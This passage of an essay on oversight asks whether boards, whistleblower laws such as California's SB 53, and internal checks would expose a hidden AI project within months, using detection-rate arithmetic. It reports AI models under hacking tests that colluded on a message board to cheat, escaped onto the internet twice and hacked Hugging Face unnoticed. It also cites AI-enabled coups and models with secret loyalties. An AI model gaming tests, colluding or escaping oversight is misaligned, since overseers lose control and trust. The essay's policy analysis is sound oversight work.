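3. Somebody outside the group sees enough to suspect something.
4. That person can safely reach someone with the power to check.
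5. The check comes in time to matter.

The argument works only if all five hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the project would have only about a one-in-three chance of being discovered in time.

### People and computing power

Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a training run for a frontier model at close to $1 billion in 2025. Nobody could train one with spare hours and borrowed equipment, the way the Toshiba executive developed his laptop. A board that approves large investments ought to hear about spending on this scale, although Olympus's directors approved one part of a huge fraud in 15 minutes.

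A secret project may not need a new training run, which is the best objection to this premise. Insiders could use a model the company already has for a purpose they keep secret. The directors would know the model existed and would have approved its cost, but they would not know what insiders were using it for.

A project may also need fewer people than it once did. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that disclosures from two leading labs show AI increasingly building the next version of itself. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) described a report suggesting that AI has dramatically sped up Anthropic's AI development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

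The more people understand a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Suppose each person who understands a project has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 78 percent with 300 people, about as many as worked on Google's Dragonfly, and 5 percent with ten.

Insiders don't decide independently whether to speak up, because they share managers, loyalties and fears. Volkswagen's engineers kept their secret for years even though many of them knew it. But Dragonfly and Greyball both came out because employees went to the press, and a project that used AI in place of some engineers would have fewer people who might resign in protest or talk to a reporter.

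In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could remove this obstacle by doing the work those others did.

### Records that nobody reads

The premise about records is the safest of the five. A large AI project leaves behind code, messages, access logs, computing budgets and cloud records. But nobody outside the Dragonfly project is known to have noticed its traces in Google's shared code before the leak.

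More recently, in May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, the models set up a message board on the company's systems, where they swapped ideas for cheating on the tests, and eventually got out onto the internet. Staff didn't notice for weeks. Two days after they cleaned up the system, the models got out again. Staff learned of the second escape only in July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

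The episode shows that weeks of unusual activity can go unnoticed on the systems of a company that has strong reasons to look for it, although in this case no manager was trying to hide anything. OpenAI's researchers could later use the models' recorded reasoning to prove what had happened and work out why the models had teamed up, but the records had not helped anyone notice the activity.

There may also be too many records for people to read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. If AI does more of the work at these companies, their records will grow faster than the number of people who can check them.

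### Seeing enough to suspect something

A locked laboratory and a team that won't discuss its work would attract attention at most companies, but they are normal at an AI company because rivals and foreign governments would like to steal its unreleased models. Delaney and Acharya want companies to guard these models more tightly, perhaps with security clearances for key staff. This is sensible advice, but a company that follows it will have fewer people who could notice a project that the board doesn't know about.

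Protecting a model from theft conflicts less with informing the board than it seems to. A company can restrict the model and the details of how to build it, which are what a thief needs, to a very small group. It can still tell directors that the project exists, what it is for, who runs it and how many resources it uses, which is all they need to know.

Outsiders have even less evidence. They could test a Volkswagen on the road or buy a GM ignition switch, but nobody can buy an unreleased model. The closest parallel among the older cases is Chewco, which gave outsiders nothing to measure.

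Outsiders may notice what a hidden model does without being able to prove whose model it is. Hugging Face, for example, knew that some AI models had broken in, but not whose they were. If insiders used a model only for research inside the company, outsiders might have nothing to notice.

One reason to think a secret project would be noticed is that AI companies employ people who are unusually worried about AI. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to find a way to slow AI down if progress became too fast, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Volkswagen's engine department had no comparable group of worried employees. Such employees are probably more likely than most to ask about something odd, but only if they see it.

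### Whom an employee can safely tell

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they may not protect someone who reports a hidden AI project, which may be legal. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) notes that 44 states let employees sue if a company fires them for a disclosure in the public interest, but courts have required the employee to point to a specific law that the company violated.

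Federal laws on financial reporting help only if the secret misleads investors. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing in part that the company had deceived investors by breaking its public promises about safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that had promised nothing would give its staff no grounds for such a complaint. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects whistleblowers at publicly traded companies, and Anthropic became one in November 2026. An Anthropic employee who found a large project missing from what the company told shareholders might have a case, but she would have to present her worry about AI as a worry about securities fraud.

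California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects AI employees specifically. Its protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Covered employees are also protected when they report violations of SB 53.

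An engineer who keeps the data centers running is probably not a "covered employee". She might be the first to notice a large amount of computing that no known project explains, but she would have only California's ordinary protection for people who report lawbreaking. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) traced the narrow definition of "covered employee" to late amendments.

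California's SB 53 might make some hidden projects illegal. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their most powerful models inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Executives who kept a dangerous model out of this process would probably be breaking the framework, and any employee could report that as a violation of law.

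However, the law has large gaps. It covers only models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company must publish a report on a model only when it gives outsiders access to it, and the law does not require anyone to tell the directors that a model exists. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of the cost of a frontier training run.

The law's most useful provision for a board may be the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must provide for covered employees. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may withhold a report from an officer accused in it, but doesn't have to. Luskin (2025) criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but praised the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights.

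New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while government bodies verify it, and adds that the state still has to build up its capacity to verify. Until it does, it would struggle to tell a summary that leaves out a hidden model from an honest one.

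The Hugging Face hack exposed another gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the hack and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report under the law involve actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law.

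Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, extending the protection to contractors. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider the Grassley bill the strongest proposal so far because it covers risks that are not yet illegal, which include many of the most serious ones. By October, the defense bill had passed the House and a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

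This would cover a researcher who knew that a hidden model could help someone build a weapon. It might not cover the data center engineer, who has seen an unexplained project but doesn't know enough about it to say that it is dangerous. Laws that depend on danger therefore give less protection to people who have noticed a secret project but don't understand it. Wilson and colleagues would also protect reports that a company has broken its public commitments. If a company had publicly promised to tell its board about every large project, the engineer could report the broken promise without having to judge the danger.

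Other bills would make companies report more. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. A version published in November adds self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Congress could also weaken the existing rules. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

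A 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of European Union law. The EU's AI Act also protects whistleblowers, and in late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* But the AI Act exempts research and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. Insiders who kept a model for their own research might therefore breach no EU law, and anyone who reported them would then have no clear protection under these rules.

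In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. Transformer criticized the policy for lacking specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In late 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy. It had already promised staff, in the October 2024 version of its safety rules (the Responsible Scaling Policy), an anonymous way to report violations to the officer in charge of those rules, and a route to the board for reports about that officer. That promise would cover a hidden project only if the project broke one of the rules.

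A company can close this gap itself by requiring every project above a certain size to go on a list the board sees. Hiding a project would then break a company rule even if the project was neither dangerous nor illegal. A rule of this kind gave Google's privacy team its power over Dragonfly.

Even good protection for whistleblowers may work too slowly. A federal inquiry into whether Boeing had retaliated against one of them, John Barnett, took nearly four years, according to Wilson and colleagues. SB 53 at least lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

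### Six months is not long

The premise about timing is the weakest. It would be unremarkable for only insiders at an AI company to know about a model for six months. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as early as summer 2027. If that is even roughly right, a few months with such a system could matter more than years with an older one.

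Bryant and Eckard estimated that American price-fixing cartels had at most about a 15 percent chance of indictment each year. At that rate, the chance of exposing a six-month project before it ends is:

1 − 0.85^(1/2) ≈ 0.08

So the project would finish undetected about 92 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of exposing it within six months, overseers would need a monthly rate *m* such that:

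(1 − *m*)^6 = 0.10, which gives *m* ≈ 0.32

That is 32 percent a month, or 99 percent a year.

| Annual detection rate | Exposed within 3 months | Exposed within 6 months | Exposed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 15 percent | 4 percent | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| 56 percent | 19 percent | 34 percent | 56 percent |
| 99 percent | 68 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |

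The 56 percent row uses the first-year detection rate for ordinary workplace frauds. Even at that rate, about two-thirds of six-month projects would finish undetected. The shortest of the eleven famous secrets, Enron's Raptors, lasted 14 months.

None of these rates comes from AI companies, where the rate could be much higher or lower. But it would have to be very high for the optimistic argument to hold for a short project.

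After someone notices the project, someone must still confirm the facts and act on them. If an employee's warning took three months to reach the directors, as it could in a quarterly summary, someone would have to notice a six-month project in its first three months for the directors to hear of it before it ended. For a 90 percent chance of that, the chance of someone noticing would have to be 54 percent each month. Shortening the delay may be easier than finding more ways to notice the project.

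### Checks that answer particular failures

No single check is likely to have a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret project in a given month, but several together might. Four independent checks with a 10 percent chance each would have a combined chance of 34 percent. The older cases can help identify which checks to choose.

| Check | Failure it answers | What overseers would do at an AI company |
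|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Volkswagen and Theranos passed tests that did not measure what customers got | The board appoints testers who choose which models to examine, including unreleased ones |
| A technical reviewer who reports to the board | Many of Enron's directors did not understand the Raptors they approved | The reviewer reads code and computing records directly, without asking management for a summary |
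| A register of projects and of excluded reviewers | Google's privacy and security reviewers missed the meeting on Dragonfly | Teams list every large project, and reviewers list each one they could not examine |
| Directors questioning junior staff | Theranos's laboratory staff understood the problem within months, but its directors heard mostly from Holmes | Directors regularly talk to engineers, security staff and reviewers without managers present |
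| Protected reporting | Sherron Watkins's warning went to Kenneth Lay, who had approved the deals | Reports go at once to an independent director and, if necessary, to a regulator |

Outside testers can check whether a model does what the company claims, but they can't find a model nobody has told them about, so they depend on a complete register. The register also needs an outside check, and the simplest would be to compare the computing power the company pays for with the amount its listed projects use.

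Government testers could help too. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates some models before release, but only with the companies' consent. Delaney and Acharya suggest starting these evaluations earlier in development and requiring companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems. Testing takes time and gives more people access to valuable models, which increases the risk of theft.

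**A technical reviewer** would be expensive and unpopular, because the job requires someone who could be building models instead, with access to nearly everything. The reviewer also needs protection from the executives under review. If the chief executive can dismiss the reviewer, set the reviewer's bonus or decide which systems to open, the board may learn only what the chief executive wants it to see, as inspectors did when Holmes gave them a tour of Theranos.

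A register costs less but creates paperwork, and researchers will resent having to list every small experiment. A threshold based on computing power would spare most of them. The list of excluded reviewers may reveal more than the list of projects, because a team can make a project sound dull, but a reviewer who was refused access can simply record the refusal. The register fails if the chief executive can exempt projects without the board's approval.

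**Talking to junior staff** takes little effort, but its usefulness depends heavily on whom the directors choose. As a rough calculation, suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees know enough to be suspicious. If the directors talk to 30 employees at random, they have a 26 percent chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If all ten work in a group of 100 whose jobs bring them into contact with computing records, security or model reviews, and the directors pick their 30 at random from that group, the chance rises to 98 percent.

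Directors who meet the right person may still not get a candid answer. People talk more freely when these conversations are routine, because having one doesn't single them out. The directors also have to ask about specific facts, such as whether anyone has told the employee to stay away from a project or leave something out of a review. The answer to a general question, like the one Adam Yedidia put to Sam Bankman-Fried, gives the person asking much less to act on.

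**Protected reporting** is the only one of the five that can work on the day somebody becomes suspicious. It also attracts complaints about ordinary quarrels, so somebody has to sort the reports. Whoever does this decides what the directors hear, so a legal department that answers to the chief executive is a poor choice for the job.

### False alarms

A board that looks hard for hidden projects will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 yearly reviews of AI companies are at companies with a secret project. If the checks catch 90 percent of the real cases and raise false alarms in 5 percent of the other reviews, they will produce nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 percent of the alarms will be correct.

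These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem. Treating each alarm as proof would be as bad a mistake as ignoring alarms because most are false. The sensible response is a quick second check, such as asking what an unlisted project is for and letting the technical reviewer look at it within days. A board should want much stronger evidence before it dismisses anyone. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 without a full inquiry, and the decision did not last.

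### If the chief executive controls the checks

The combined rate of 34 percent a month is correct only if the four checks are independent, and they aren't if one person can weaken them all. If each check independently has a 10 percent chance of exposing the project each month, the four together would expose a six-month project 92 percent of the time. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the chief executive has disabled all of them, that figure drops to 64 percent. Adding more checks that the chief executive could disable in the same way would never raise it above 70 percent, but adding one outside the chief executive's control could.

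The chief executive may also control the board, as at Theranos, where Holmes could have replaced any director. In such a company, a technical reviewer who reports to the board ultimately reports to the chief executive, and so does everyone who reads the anonymous complaints. Only outsiders, such as regulators, courts, large suppliers and the press, are independent of the chief executive.

Researchers have proposed several ways to involve outsiders more. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to share information about their models' abilities and their use of computing power with several independent groups, and to let more than one group use the most capable systems, so that no small circle has exclusive access. They also want auditors to look for "secret loyalties", hidden instructions or training that make a model serve a particular person. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte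 Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose written rules on who may use a model inside the company and for what, an oversight board for internal use, and disclosure to the government.

California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency recommends independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, openness about AI that does AI research, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor Newsom had already signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

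Testing that begins during training would address the main weakness of SB 53's public reports, which come only when outsiders get access to a model. Testers would still depend on the company to tell them that training had started, unless they could check its account against someone else's records. The recommendations are not law, but Hashim and colleagues report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January 2027 to put them into effect. If a bill follows, its usefulness against hidden projects will depend largely on whether inspectors are allowed to look for models that the company has not listed.
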